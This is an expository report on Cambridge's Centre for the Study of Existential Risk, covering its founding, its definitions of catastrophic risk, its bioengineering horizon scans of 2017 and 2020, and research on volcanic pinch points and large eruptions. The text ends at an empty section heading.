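# Biological, volcanic and climate research at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and its bearing on the centre's AI work

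## What CSER studies and why it studies many risks together

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) is a research centre at the University of Cambridge. Its staff study events that could end humanity or bring down civilisation, and look for ways to make them less likely or less deadly. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a catastrophe of similar magnitude. Possible existential risks include engineered pandemics, extreme climate change, nuclear war and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats* (Feder, 2026), an article in *Physics Today*, reported that only a handful of centres work on several existential risks, while most groups pick one, such as climate change or nuclear war.

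### Three founders and what they feared

The philosopher Huw Price, the cosmologist Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a software engineer who helped to found Skype, started CSER in 2012. The idea goes back to a taxi ride Price and Tallinn shared in Copenhagen the year before. In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, Price (2013) recalled that Tallinn thought himself as likely to die in an AI-related accident as from heart disease or cancer, though he was not always that pessimistic. Price was about to take up a chair at Cambridge, where he already knew Rees, and he brought Rees and Tallinn together.

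Rees worried instead about biotechnology, which got most of the attention in his work and still does. His 2003 book on the prospects of the human race put the chance of civilisation ending this century as high as 50:50, according to Whitehead in *Cambridge University study centre focuses on risks that could annihilate mankind*. In 2026, Rees told Feder that his worst nightmare was an engineered pandemic or the breakdown of the global networks for electricity and the internet. He said that outsiders can detect someone building a nuclear weapon, but a lone person in a laboratory can create a pathogen.

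Price came to the subject through AI, though he had seen no strong case for being as gloomy as Tallinn was in the taxi. He argued that human intelligence is a product of biological accident and constraint, since the brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on very little energy. That intelligence has stayed more or less constant for many thousands of years, and it explains why humans dominate other species. Machines need not share these constraints, he reasoned, so they may come to do what brains do, much faster and better. He saw no compelling grounds for confidence that this would go well, and he thought that was reason enough to study it, though he did not claim to know that it would go badly.

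AI was the most prominent risk in the first plans for the centre. The Kurzweil Library's *The Cambridge Project for Existential Risk* (2012) quotes the founders' public statement of June 2012, which lists AI first, then biotechnology and artificial life, nanotechnology and the possible extreme effects of climate change. When the University of Cambridge announced the project that November, its article was mostly about AI and did little more than mention the other dangers. The article began with the mathematician I. J. Good, who predicted in 1965 that an ultra-intelligent machine would set off an "intelligence explosion".

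Natural disasters were outside the plan. Price wrote that the founders used "existential risks" to mean, roughly, catastrophic risks to the species that are "our fault", because they arise from human technologies. He acknowledged that asteroids and extreme volcanic eruptions could also wipe humanity out, though he considered them comparatively well studied and arguably comparatively minor. But CSER researchers have since published on volcanoes.

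Hebden (2015), in *Playing with Technological Dominoes*, credits Rees with the centre's quick move to a broad range of topics, including synthetic biology, runaway climate change and geoengineering. Since the statement of June 2012 already named biotechnology and climate change, he probably influenced how much weight these subjects received more than whether they were included. The people around the project disagreed from the start about how to rank the risks. Price mentions a Cambridge zoologist who was most worried about designer bacteria and found AI risk far-fetched by comparison, but admitted to being no expert on it.

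### Programmes, people and money

For its first three years, CSER was more a network than a workplace. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh joined in November 2012 to build it up, and raised enough from grants and individual donors to pay for three postdoctoral researchers. The first started in September 2015.

The centre opened its seminar series that spring with a debate about experiments that made the H5N1 bird flu virus transmissible through the air between ferrets. In Hebden's account, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch combined the low chance of an accidental release with the death toll of the pandemic that might follow, which could exceed a billion. He calculated at least 2,000 expected deaths for each year that one laboratory did such work, and he thought the research too dangerous even if his figure was wrong by a factor of 1,000. Derek Smith, a co-author of one of the H5N1 studies, replied that nobody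 could know which mutations mattered, or whether vaccines would stop them, without doing the research.

The names of the early projects reflect Price's focus on technology. CSER (2015) advertised its first posts under the title "Towards a Science of Extreme Technological Risk", with work on ethics and on foresight among the options. A three-year project called Managing Extreme Technological Risk followed, with money from the Templeton World Charity Foundation. By February 2020 CSER described its research under four headings:

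- Global Catastrophic Biological Risks
- Extreme Risks and the Global Environment
- Risks from Artificial Intelligence
- Managing Extreme Technological Risks

The centre's website later added Global Systemic Risk, Global Justice and Global Catastrophic Risk, and A Science of Global Risk, bringing the total to seven. Systemic risk arises from the connections between systems, which can allow a local failure to spread or grow.

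CSER's *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* describes a biological programme that covers disease outbreaks, military interest in biotechnology, foresight, and the rules and habits that govern research. The foresight work includes two horizon scans of bioengineering, in which experts proposed, discussed and scored little-known issues. Lalitha Sundaram has written on the regulation of synthetic biology, and Freya Jephcott on how to investigate outbreaks of unknown cause. Charlotte Hammer is an assistant professor in health security.

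On the environmental side, Luke Kemp has written about ecological breakdown and Asaf Tzachor leads a project on food security. Lara Mani, the main figure in the volcano work, developed video games about volcanic danger in the Eastern Caribbean for her doctorate. CSER hired her in January 2020 to find out how best to communicate global risk, and three years later she was the first author of the chapter on natural catastrophes in CSER's tenth-anniversary book.

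Ó hÉigeartaigh directs the AI programme, AI: Futures and Responsibility. Shahar Avin developed a role-playing exercise about the future of AI, and John Burden came from computer science to study general AI systems and their risks. SJ Beard works across the projects, largely on methods for assessing systemic risks such as those from climate change.

The divisions are loose, and Kemp, for example, also led the second bioengineering scan. The centre has also helped to build AI institutions. According to CSER's *About us*, it helped to organise a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico that led to an open letter on safe and beneficial AI, and in 2016 it launched the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a ten-year, £10 million venture.

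Templeton funded both the earlier technological programme and A Science of Global Risk, the project that brought Mani in. The Isaac Newton Trust gave a five-year grant for 2019 to 2024, alongside matching funds from other donors, and the Grantham Foundation for the Protection of the Environment has funded a post on systemic and environmental risk. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit with a strong interest in AI, gave $1,000,000, and its support allowed CSER to fund a director's post for five years. In its notice of the grant, *University of Cambridge* (2023), the institute singled out papers on catastrophic climate change and huge volcanic eruptions for praise.

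### Existential and global catastrophic risk

Price's rough 2013 definition classified risks by their origin, so a volcanic eruption could not be an existential risk however many people it killed. CSER's researchers later settled on definitions based on outcome, so both natural and man-made dangers can qualify.

The clearest description of global catastrophic risks is in *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, which Avin, Sundaram and three colleagues prepared for a UK parliamentary committee. It describes them as risks that could bring severe loss of life or value across the whole globe, but acknowledges that the threshold is unsettled. Some key works set it at the death of 10% or more of humanity, which is over 800 million people today, while others set it as low as 10 million deaths. The same pandemic or eruption can therefore count as a global catastrophe under one definition but not under another.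 The submission counts the Black Death as a global catastrophe.

Existential risks are worse because they leave no meaningful recovery. Avin and colleagues use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, under which a risk is existential if it threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life early or to permanently and drastically destroy its potential for a desirable future. No such catastrophe has happened to humanity, so nobody can estimate the risk by counting past cases, and any defence has to be in place beforehand.

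The second half of Bostrom's definition depends on what one considers a desirable future. The anniversary book, *The Era of Global Risk* (Beard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), notes this and suggests that it might be best to treat extinction risk and existential risk as separate concepts. It also defines global catastrophe by more than a death toll. A catastrophe can be a disaster that governments and companies together cannot control, or the failure of critical global systems, including the institutions and technologies that people call civilisation.

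### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Suppose the same earthquake strikes two towns of 50,000 people. In the first, the houses are unreinforced brick, the only hospital is old, and a single bridge carries the road, the water main and the power line. In the second, builders have followed a strict code for decades, and there are several routes in and out. The first town loses thousands of people and has no clean water for weeks, while the second has a few injuries and cracked plaster.

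A hazard is an event or process that can do harm, in this case the earthquake, which was identical in both towns. Exposure means the people, buildings and systems in the hazard's path. It was also about equal, with 50,000 people in each town, whereas the same earthquake under an empty desert would have involved almost no exposure. The towns differed in vulnerability, which is how badly the exposed people and systems suffer when the hazard strikes. Risk depends on all three. Governments cannot stop earthquakes, but they can reduce exposure and vulnerability by changing where and how people build.

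Avin and colleagues use an earthquake to make the same point to Parliament. They call it "dangerously simplistic" to concentrate on single hazards such as asteroids, new technologies or climate change, because the danger of each depends on the society it affects. For climate change, they would ask how heat stress and sea-level rise each combine with hunger, international conflict or future attempts at geoengineering, and they see little use in debating whether either is severe enough on its own to count as an extreme risk. For a new technology, they would look at whether competition gives its makers a reason to release something unsafe. Their submission also draws on a 2018 classification by Avin and others, which sorts catastrophes by the critical system that fails, the way the harm spreads and the failure to prevent it.

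### The centre in 2026

CSER is now part of Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, which opened in November 2023. The institute also includes two centres concerned with AI: the Leverhulme Centre, which CSER launched in 2016, and the newer Centre for Human-Inspired AI.

CSER's director is S. M. Amadae, a political scientist who came from the University of Helsinki in March 2025. Her predecessor, the historian Matthew Connelly, became director in July 2023. According to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae* page, she researches nuclear war and security, climate change and collective action, and how AI affects people's ability to govern catastrophic risks. She had worked with CSER before, co-writing a study of machine learning and nuclear weapons with Avin. In May 2026 the centre launched an open textbook and course on nuclear weapons that she developed with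 colleagues in Cambridge and Helsinki. In the University of Cambridge's *Nuclear weapons are back in the headlines*, she warned that leaders may have only about 15 minutes to make a nuclear decision and might default to AI systems, some of which tend to favour rapid escalation.

CSER also launched a one-year master's degree in global risk and resilience in 2025. Feder reports that the first class, about 30 students from 14 countries, graduated in July 2026. Their backgrounds ranged from mathematics to medicine. In September 2026, the University of Cambridge opened applications for a doctoral programme of the same name, with the first students due to start in October 2027.

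The staff do some of their work outside the university. One researcher developed a bond index project to help large investors see where their money goes, so that they can choose not to fund fossil fuels or AI, for example. Others have worked inside government agencies. The centre has also taken part in role-playing exercises with military leaders, and Amadae told Feder that it was surprisingly easy to talk them into buying more types of weapons.

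### The stated case for one centre

In the same *Physics Today* article, Amadae said the centre covers many risks because their effects spill over into one another. A volcanic eruption, climate change and a nuclear winter (the cold and dark that could follow if smoke from burning cities blocked the sun) can all leave people short of food. Studying several threats together therefore allows a "broader-minded analysis" than studying one at a time. She also argued that a single measure to build resilience can help against multiple risks.

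Stephen Luby, a co-founder of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, told Feder that he is helping to design a bioreactor that turns waste methane into protein for fish farming. In a food shortage, the protein would be useful whether the harvest had failed because of ash, drought or war.

Daniel Holz, the physicist who founded a similar laboratory at the University of Chicago, applies this reasoning to AI. He said people who worry about AI generally worry about "AI plus something else": nuclear command, infrastructure, cyberattacks or disinformation. He thinks nobody can understand these threats without looking at how they connect.

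CSER had argued along these lines before Amadae arrived. Avin and colleagues advised Parliament to put money and effort into systems where several risks meet, such as power, food and the channels through which people share information and make decisions together. On its *Global Systemic Risk* page, CSER criticises scholars for usually studying AI, biotechnology, climate change and nuclear war separately, although all of them threaten the same highly interconnected society. Small shocks can cascade through that society, and slow stresses can wear down its ability to absorb shocks.

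According to its *Managing Extreme Technological Risks* page, CSER's "hypothesis" for this older technological programme was that studying these risks together in one centre, with close links to technologists and policymakers, would uncover new insights and approaches. This is a bolder claim than Amadae's point about shared consequences and shared defences. One can agree with her that a food reserve is useful after both an eruption and a nuclear war, and still doubt that research on eruptions changes how anyone thinks about AI.

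## The bioengineering horizon scans of 2017 and 2020

CSER's two bioengineering horizon scans each produced a list of 20 issues that the participants thought might soon matter, and enough time has passed to see how some of them turned out. The zoologist William Sutherland and his colleagues had developed the scanning procedure for conservation, where they use it every year. According to CSER's *Bioengineering horizon scanning*, Bonnie Wintle, then a research associate at the centre, led the first scan over five months. The University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and a synthetic biology group at Cambridge helped organise that scan.

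### From 70 issues to 20

Wintle, Boehm and colleagues published the results in 2017 in *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering*. The 27 participants all worked in the UK or the US, and each submitted short summaries of two to five developments that could substantially affect global society.

The organisers wanted issues of similar breadth, because broad topics tend to score higher than specific ones but give policymakers little to act on. They sent round a sample topic framed at five levels of breadth. The changing regulation of "gain-of-function" experiments, which give organisms such as viruses new abilities, was about right. Research that could both help and harm humanity was too broad, and one symposium on pausing some of it was too narrow.

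After the organisers merged duplicates, 70 issues remained. They removed the proposers' names and asked participants to score each issue from 1 to 1,000 for "suitability", a combination of plausibility, novelty and potential impact over roughly the next 20 years. Participants also marked the issues they had already heard of. The organisers ranked the issues by average score and cut the list to 34, though participants rescued two issues that were about to be dropped.

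Two or three people then looked into each surviving issue before the workshop. They had not proposed the issue and were generally not experts on it. The discussion could therefore draw on the proposer, anyone else who knew the field, and a few people who had studied the evidence as newcomers.

The group met in Cambridge in November 2016, discussed the issues one by one and privately scored them again. The top 20 became the draft list. The participants then merged two issues, which made room for the one ranked 21st, and voted to replace brain–machine interfaces because the topic fell outside biological engineering. The scores of the final 20 were so close that Wintle and colleagues did not publish a ranking. They grouped the issues by whether they would be most relevant within five years, in five to ten years, or later.

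The list does not represent CSER's view of the worst dangers in biology. Wintle and colleagues left out some issues, such as the extreme risk from a small malicious group with growing access to resources, because bioengineers already discussed them widely. That risk is close to Martin Rees's worst nightmare. They left out others, such as xenobiology (the attempt to build life on unfamiliar chemistry), as too improbable, too difficult or too far off.

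### Why the organisers standardised the scores

People use a scale from 1 to 1,000 very differently. Some give almost everything about 800, while others use the whole range. If the organisers had simply averaged the raw scores, those who spread their scores widely would have had more influence on the ranking. They therefore converted each score into a z-score:

z = (score − that person's mean) / that person's standard deviation

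The standard deviation measures how widely a person's scores spread around their mean. A z-score of +1 means the person scored the issue one standard deviation above their own mean.

In an invented example, two scorers, Ana and Ben, each score three issues. Ana's scores have a mean of 800 and a standard deviation of 20, while Ben's have a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 400.

| Issue | Ana's score (z) | Ben's score (z) | Average score | Average z |
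|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud laboratories | 800 (0) | 900 (+1) | 850 | +0.5 |
| Edible vaccines | 820 (+1) | 100 (−1) | 460 | 0 |
| Pig organs | 780 (−1) | 500 (0) | 640 | −0.5 |

Pig organs easily beat edible vaccines on raw scores, because Ben scored pig organs 400 points higher, while Ana scored edible vaccines only 40 points higher. But 40 points is a large gap for Ana. Once both sets of scores are on the same scale, edible vaccines come second and pig organs last.

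Converting scores to z-scores removes differences in how highly each person rated the issues overall. If Ben thought all three issues were poor and Ana thought all three were excellent, their z-scores would not show it. A z-score also depends on the other issues on the list, so a +1 from 2017 does not mean the same as a +1 from 2020.

### How far the scorers agreed

They agreed rather little, at least in the first round. Wintle and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, and got 0.150. They also compared participants in pairs, using a correlation that is 1 when two people rank the issues in the same order and about 0 when their rankings are unrelated. The median was 0.112. Of the 210 pairs, 48 had a statistically significant correlation, when chance alone would produce about ten. (The number of pairs implies that the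 calculation covered 21 scorers, not all 27 participants.)

Wintle and colleagues call this agreement "substantial" and describe a core of shared opinion. The figures rule out everyone scoring at random. Still, a typical pair of participants ranked the 70 issues in nearly unrelated orders. Discussion may have brought them closer, but the published figures cover only the scores from before the workshop. A different group of experts would probably have produced a noticeably different list, even in the same year.

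### What changed in 2020

Sutherland also worked on the second scan, under Kemp. In *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, Kemp, Adam and colleagues call the method the IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate", but its core was the same as in the first scan.

| | 2017 scan | 2020 scan |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 27, from the UK and US | 38, from six continents |
| Issues at the start | 70 | 83 |
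| Shortlist | 34 | 41 |
| Workshop | November 2016 | October 2019 |
| Final list | 20 | 20 |

Kemp and colleagues give the number of countries as 13 but name 14. Half of the participants were new, and a higher proportion were social scientists. Only 25 of the 38 attended the workshop, which had nobody from Peru, Zambia or Malaysia.

The organisers also changed how people argued. Proposers had to stay silent until at least three others had spoken about their issue. While the group was collecting issues, two participants secretly acted as devil's advocates, with instructions to suggest more speculative and transformative ones. Two others argued against the prevailing view at the workshop. Of the nine issues the devil's advocates suggested, six reached the shortlist and four the final 20.

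Discussion seems to have changed many minds. Eleven of the final 20 issues, including four of the top five, had been outside the top 20 in the first round. Kemp and colleagues take this as a sign that deliberation worked. It may well have, but 13 of the original participants were missing from the second vote, so part of the shift could have come from a change of voters. Even where participants did change their minds, their new rankings were not necessarily better.

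The two final lists have little in common. Kemp and colleagues give three likely reasons:

- **A wider definition.** They now counted any application of ideas, principles and techniques to the engineering of biological systems. This let in neuronal probes and the governance of cognitive enhancement, which the 2017 definition would have excluded.
- **Different people.** The new participants brought other specialities and came from more parts of the world.
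- **A changed world.** All the research behind the neuronal probes issue was less than three years old, for example, and the outlook for the climate had worsened.

The scoring rule probably contributed too, because participants gave credit for novelty and an issue that the first scan had publicised was less novel three years later. Some subjects did return in another form. For example, the 2017 list had 3D-printed body parts and the 2020 list had organs from gene-edited pigs.

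Even so, many of the "novel" issues were not very new to the people scoring them. On average, 69% of participants had already heard of an issue on the final 2020 list. The conservation scanners are stricter about novelty. In *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues treated an issue as too well known if more than 55% of participants had heard of it, although participants could ask to keep one they thought significant enough.

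### What became of some of the issues

The participants in the 2017 scan put human genome editing in the group most relevant within five years. In November 2018, about a year after the scan came out, the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of two girls whose genomes he had edited when they were embryos. Kemp and colleagues misdated the announcement to late 2019 in their original article, but the reprint in *Bioengineering Horizon Scan 2020* (Kemp, Adam and colleagues, 2024) has the right year.

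A vaccine platform is a reusable system that scientists can quickly adapt to a new disease. The 2017 participants saw that platforms were important for pandemics but placed them in the slowest group, more than ten years away. Covid-19 arrived about two years later, and by the time of the second scan, developers were already adapting platforms they had built for influenza, SARS and Ebola. The first mRNA vaccine, which carries genetic instructions that its makers can rewrite for a new virus, went into general use in December 2020.

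The participants chose the right subject but badly misjudged the timing. They also didn't mention mRNA, the technology that mattered most. Their examples were antibodies grown in plants and standard parts for influenza vaccines. But they warned that political and economic barriers could keep such technologies from people who needed them, and many poorer countries did wait much longer for Covid vaccines.

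The same list had a separate entry on making vaccines in plants, which featured the Canadian company Medicago. In a 2012 test, Medicago had produced ten million doses of influenza vaccine within a month for a challenge from the US military's research agency. Canada approved Medicago's plant-based Covid vaccine in 2022, but its owner closed the company the following year. The 2020 participants expected pig organs to matter in ten years or more, but surgeons in Maryland transplanted a gene-edited pig heart into a patient in January 2022, though he lived for only two months.

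Cloud laboratories carry out experiments, largely by robot, for customers who send instructions over the internet. The 2020 participants expected these laboratories to spread within five years. They worried that a laboratory might not ask why a customer wanted an experiment, and that nobody had written adequate biosecurity guidelines for such laboratories. The 2017 list had already mentioned cloud laboratories in an entry on information security. Another 2017 entry contained a prediction that AI software would design experiments for technicians or robots to carry out.

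That has begun to happen. In 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University described a system in which a language model planned chemistry experiments and wrote working instructions for a cloud laboratory. In early 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that a model had designed repeated rounds of experiments for Ginkgo's automated laboratory. But well-resourced organisations ran these demonstrations, so they are little evidence of how far cloud laboratories have opened biology to outsiders, which was the main concern in 2020.

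Function-based protein design looks like the best prediction on either list. It means starting with a function and working back to a protein that can perform it. The 2020 participants thought machine learning could revolutionise this slow process, and they put protein design in the group for the next five years. Later that year, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the structures of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments can determine them. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to two of its developers and to David Baker, a pioneer of computational protein design.

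By 2025, researchers were using AI to design enzymes for particular reactions and new proteins, including antibodies, that attach to chosen targets. In 2026, such tools are a normal part of drug research. Kemp and colleagues had also imagined a catalyst for any desired organic reaction, and the enzymes of 2025 fell far short of that. They warned about misuse as well, and in 2025 companies that make DNA to order updated their screening software to catch more AI-designed versions of harmful proteins. The forecast was good, though Kemp and colleagues could already cite work from 2019 on machine learning and protein structure.

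### How well horizon scans perform

A few impressive successes are easy to pick out of 40 issues, so they don't measure the scans' accuracy. That would require following up every issue, including the dull and failed ones, and deciding beforehand what would count as success. When the journal's reviewers asked whether the 2017 issues had come into effect, Kemp and colleagues replied that a full analysis would need its own method and article. They highlighted some issues that had become more prominent.

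The scores do not help much here, because they are not probabilities. A participant could give 700 to a likely development with modest effects or to an unlikely one with enormous effects. If the unlikely one never happened, its score would not have been wrong. Kemp and colleagues considered asking for separate scores for plausibility, novelty and impact, and for estimates of uncertainty. They decided against it partly to save participants work and partly to keep the two scans comparable. They also argued that experts are poor at judging their own uncertainty. That may be true, but without separate estimates of plausibility, nobody can tell how well these experts judged what would happen.

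The best available evidence comes from Sutherland's conservation scans. In *Ten years on*, Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019) traced all 15 topics from their first scan, in 2009, through the scientific literature and news media. Five topics, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, appeared to have had widespread effects. Six had moderate effects, one had low effects and three had not emerged.

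Eleven out of 15 is a respectable result, and better evidence than a few anecdotes. But the scan's organisers judged the topics themselves, and they reviewed only those the scan had selected. If the topics that narrowly missed the list did just as well, the scoring and discussion added little. News coverage is also an imperfect guide to how much a topic matters.

Later reviews by the same group have been more selective. For the 2026 conservation scan, Sutherland and colleagues looked back at six issues from ten years earlier. One was artificial superintelligence, which they say has developed rapidly, although their evidence is mostly about ordinary AI used in conservation. They acknowledge that nobody can determine whether listing an issue affected what happened to it.

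Related exercises have had mixed results. *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* reports that participants in the country's previous scan, in 2020, flagged the risk of diseases spreading from animals before Covid-19 but never considered how a pandemic would affect conservation. Similarly, the experts who identified vaccine platforms as a subject to watch missed much of what followed.

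The scans take their anonymous, repeated scoring from the Delphi technique, an older method for pooling expert judgement. Some Delphi studies did make predictions that researchers could check. Kemp and colleagues cite a review of long-term health forecasts that found 14 of 18 accurate. *Delphi method applicability in drug foresight* compared predictions from 2009–2011 with the situation in Finland in 2020, and found that most of the experts had correctly foreseen a rise in drug use. These results are encouraging for Delphi as a forecasting method, but predicting whether a known trend will continue is easier than spotting something that few people have heard of.

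A scan can also be useful without being accurate if it gets people to prepare. Wintle and colleagues note that a similar exercise in Antarctic science fed into plans that later guided national investment, and that the UK's Natural Environment Research Council has drawn on the conservation scans for its strategy. In *Conservation issues on the horizon* (2019), a post on The Applied Ecologist's Blog, the organisers of those scans, who are hardly neutral, repeated a suggestion that the scans might be the most effective thing the council had ever funded.

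Kemp and colleagues intended to repeat the bioengineering scan every three years, which would have meant new editions around 2023 and 2026. No third edition appears to have followed, and the 2024 version is a reprint. The 2026 conservation scan, however, includes a major new worry in bioengineering called mirror life, which refers to hypothetical cells built from mirror images of the molecules that living things use. Such cells might evade immune systems and existing drugs, though nobody knows whether anyone can make them. By the time the conservation scan listed mirror life, other scientists had already urgently called for action to prevent the danger. Mirror life is a form of xenobiology, a subject that the 2017 participants had set aside.

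## Volcanic eruptions and extreme climate change

Volcanologists rank explosive eruptions on the Volcanic Explosivity Index (VEI), which runs from 0 to 8. Most steps up the scale represent about a tenfold increase in erupted material. People who study global disasters have usually focused on VEI 7 and 8, because eruptions that large can put enough sulphur into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. After the VEI 7 eruption of Tambora in Indonesia in 1815, frosts spread across the northern hemisphere and crops failed in Europe.

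Mani, Tzachor and Cole (2021), in *Global catastrophic risk from lower magnitude volcanic eruptions*, argued that a focus on larger eruptions is too narrow, because eruptions of VEI 3 to 6 can also do global damage if they happen in the wrong place. Shipping lanes, submarine cables and air routes converge on a few regions, some of them close to active volcanoes. Mani and her co-authors call these regions pinch points. They argue that people built these networks for efficiency at the expense of resilience, and so created a new kind of global risk.

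### Eyjafjallajökull and Pinatubo

Mani and colleagues' main evidence is a comparison of two eruptions, Eyjafjallajökull in Iceland in 2010 and Pinatubo in the Philippines in 1991. Eyjafjallajökull erupted at VEI 4. Winds carried its ash towards continental Europe, and the closure of European airspace cost the world economy about $5 billion. Pinatubo erupted at VEI 6 and was about 100 times larger, but they put its economic impact at $374 million, or $740 million in 2021 prices. They call Eyjafjallajökull the most costly eruption ever recorded.

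The low figure for Pinatubo probably leaves out much of the harm. Boyd and Cassidy (2026) wrote in *Volcanoes, climate shocks, and the next global systemic-risk trigger*, a report on a 2026 conference about volcanoes and climate, that Pinatubo reduced global maize production by 9%, more than any severe El Niño has. The eruption may have triggered an El Niño, though, which makes the effects hard to separate. The world grew roughly 500 million tonnes of maize a year at the time, and maize sold for around $100 a tonne, so a 9% loss would be worth about $4.5 billion. That is close to the cost of the airspace closure, before adjusting for inflation. Pinatubo also killed hundreds of people.

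Eyjafjallajökull is still good evidence that a modest eruption can be very expensive, but the comparison is much weaker evidence that location matters more than size.

### The seven pinch points

Mani and colleagues identify seven regions where they think the most important infrastructure is at risk.

| Pinch point | Volcanoes | What an eruption could disrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Tatun Volcanic Group | Advanced chip production and the Port of Taipei |
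| Chinese–Korean border | Mount Paektu | Flights between Seoul and Japan, shipping in the Sea of Japan |
| Luzon Strait | Luzon Volcanic Arc, including Taal and Mayon | Shipping and at least 17 submarine cables |
| Strait of Malacca | Volcanoes of Sumatra and Java, including Merapi | A route that carries 40% of global trade, and busy airspace |
| Mediterranean | Santorini, Vesuvius, Campi Flegrei | Cables, ports and the Suez Canal |
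| North Atlantic | Katla, Hekla and Grímsvötn in Iceland | Flights between London and New York |
| Pacific Northwest | Mount Rainier, Mount Baker, Glacier Peak | Seattle's airports and seaports |

The Tatun volcanoes are at the northern tip of Taiwan, on the edge of Taipei. Their known activity dates from 2.8 million to 200,000 years ago, but frequent earthquakes suggest they are still active. Taiwan is also home to TSMC, which made over 90% of the world's most advanced chips in 2021. In the scenario, thick ash closes the roads and the port that TSMC's suppliers use, while a long power failure stops production. Technology companies and carmakers around the world then run short of chips, and the disruption spreads to financial markets.

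This is plausible, but ash on Taipei would not necessarily reach the factories. TSMC has plants down the west coast as far as Tainan, roughly 250 km from the volcanoes, and has since begun to make advanced chips in Arizona. The port and the power grid look more vulnerable. The scenario also depends on how often Tatun produces a large explosive eruption, which Mani and colleagues do not estimate.

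In 2006, a magnitude 7.0 earthquake off south-west Taiwan set off underwater landslides that cut nine cables in the Luzon Strait, between Taiwan and the Philippines. Hong Kong lost up to 80% of its communication capacity, and the disruption reached global financial markets. Eleven ships took 49 days to repair the cables. An eruption could set off similar landslides, as well as tsunamis, and its ash could close the strait to ships.

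A volcanic eruption in Tonga cut the country's international cable connection for about five weeks in January 2022. But the 2006 earthquake is also evidence that the world can absorb a lot of disruption. Nine cables failed at once, causing several weeks of serious inconvenience and financial loss.

### From disruption to catastrophe

In a University of Cambridge article about the 2021 paper, Mani said that "the more probable scenarios involve lower-magnitude eruptions" that interact with society's weaknesses. Smaller eruptions are more frequent, but the chance of a catastrophe at a pinch point depends on how likely an eruption is, how likely it is to disable the infrastructure, and how likely that failure is to spread into a global catastrophe. Mani and colleagues drew a diagram of how failures might spread but did not assign a probability to any branch. If failures are extremely unlikely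 to spread that far, moderate eruptions could be common and still contribute very little to the risk of global catastrophe.

The largest loss estimates in the paper come from another Cambridge group, the Centre for Risk Studies, which estimated that a VEI 6 eruption of Merapi could cost the world $2.51 trillion in lost output over five years, and one of Mount Rainier $7.63 trillion. Both scenarios are at the top of the VEI 3–6 range, so they are a poor guide to the losses from an eruption the size of Eyjafjallajökull's. Even the larger loss is less than 2% of what the world economy produces in five years.

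It also falls far short of the stricter threshold for a global catastrophe, the death of 10% of humanity. The 2021 paper counts any event that might damage human welfare on a global scale, so a long failure of the chip supply might qualify. To meet the stricter threshold, the failure would have to contribute to something much worse, such as a war or a famine.

Moderate eruptions may pose a greater danger by changing the climate than by damaging infrastructure. In Live Science's *The world's 'hidden' volcanoes pose the greatest risk for global crisis*, the volcanologist Mike Cassidy described the 1982 eruption of El Chichón in Mexico, a VEI 5 that killed more than 2,000 people nearby. He wrote that its sulphur also cooled the northern hemisphere and pushed the African monsoon south, bringing drought to Ethiopia before the famine of 1983–85. The famine killed an estimated one million people,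 but Ethiopia was already poor and at war, so it is hard to know how many of them would have lived without the eruption.

### The one-in-six estimate for large eruptions

A year after the pinch-point paper, Mani returned to giant eruptions in *Huge volcanic eruptions* (2022), a comment in *Nature* that she wrote with Cassidy, a former visiting researcher at CSER. They estimated a one-in-six chance of a magnitude 7 eruption in the next hundred years. According to the University of Cambridge, Mani said that a volcanic catastrophe was hundreds of times more likely than an asteroid or comet strike with similar effects on the climate, yet asteroid defence received hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

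The figure comes from sulphate that eruptions left in the ice of Greenland and Antarctica. Researchers looked at ice from 60,000 to 9,000 years ago and found 69 eruptions that seem to have affected the climate more than Tambora did. After they left out a period in which they could not match the two ice records, 43,000 years remained. That makes 1.6 such eruptions per thousand years, or one every 625 years. Dividing 100 by 625 gives 16%, about one in six. If eruptions occur at random at this average rate, the chance of at least one in a century is slightly lower:

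1 − e^(−100/625) ≈ 15%

The choice of record matters much more than this correction:

| Record | Eruptions per thousand years | Chance of at least one in a century |
|---|---|---|
| Geological deposits, VEI 7, last 125,000 years | 0.3 | 3% |
| Ice cores, 60,000 to 9,000 years ago | 1.6 | 15% |
| Ice cores, last 2,500 years | 2.4 | 21% |

Geologists have certainly missed many old eruptions, so 3% is probably too low. But the ice records sulphur rather than the volume of erupted rock, so a smaller eruption rich in sulphur can count as larger than Tambora. According to Boyd and Cassidy, the volcanologist Anja Schmidt argued at the 2026 conference that VEI is therefore a poor guide to climate effects, and discussed a new index based on those effects. The one-in-six figure is best understood as the chance of a Tambora-sized shock to the climate.

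Cassidy and Mani have not always described it that way. In *The Risk of Huge Volcanic Eruptions*, they applied it to "significant global impacts", and later to "a catastrophic shock". Tambora killed an estimated 100,000 people locally and many more through hunger and disease, but the total was far below 10% of the roughly one billion people then alive. A similar eruption today would hit a world with eight times as many people and over forty times as much trade. Trade could spread the damage, but it could also bring food to places where the harvest had failed.

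The preparations that Cassidy and Mani recommend make sense even if the true chance is much lower. Scientists have located only a handful of the 97 large eruptions of the past 60,000 years, so they want more study of marine and lake sediments, especially in Southeast Asia. They also want better monitoring, because only 27% of eruptions since 1950 had a seismometer anywhere near them, and volcanologists have wanted a dedicated satellite for over twenty years. More speculatively, Cassidy and Mani call for research on ways to counter the aerosols from a huge eruption and to manipulate magma. They note that geothermal drillers have already reached magma with little collateral damage.

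### The Global Volcano Risk Alliance

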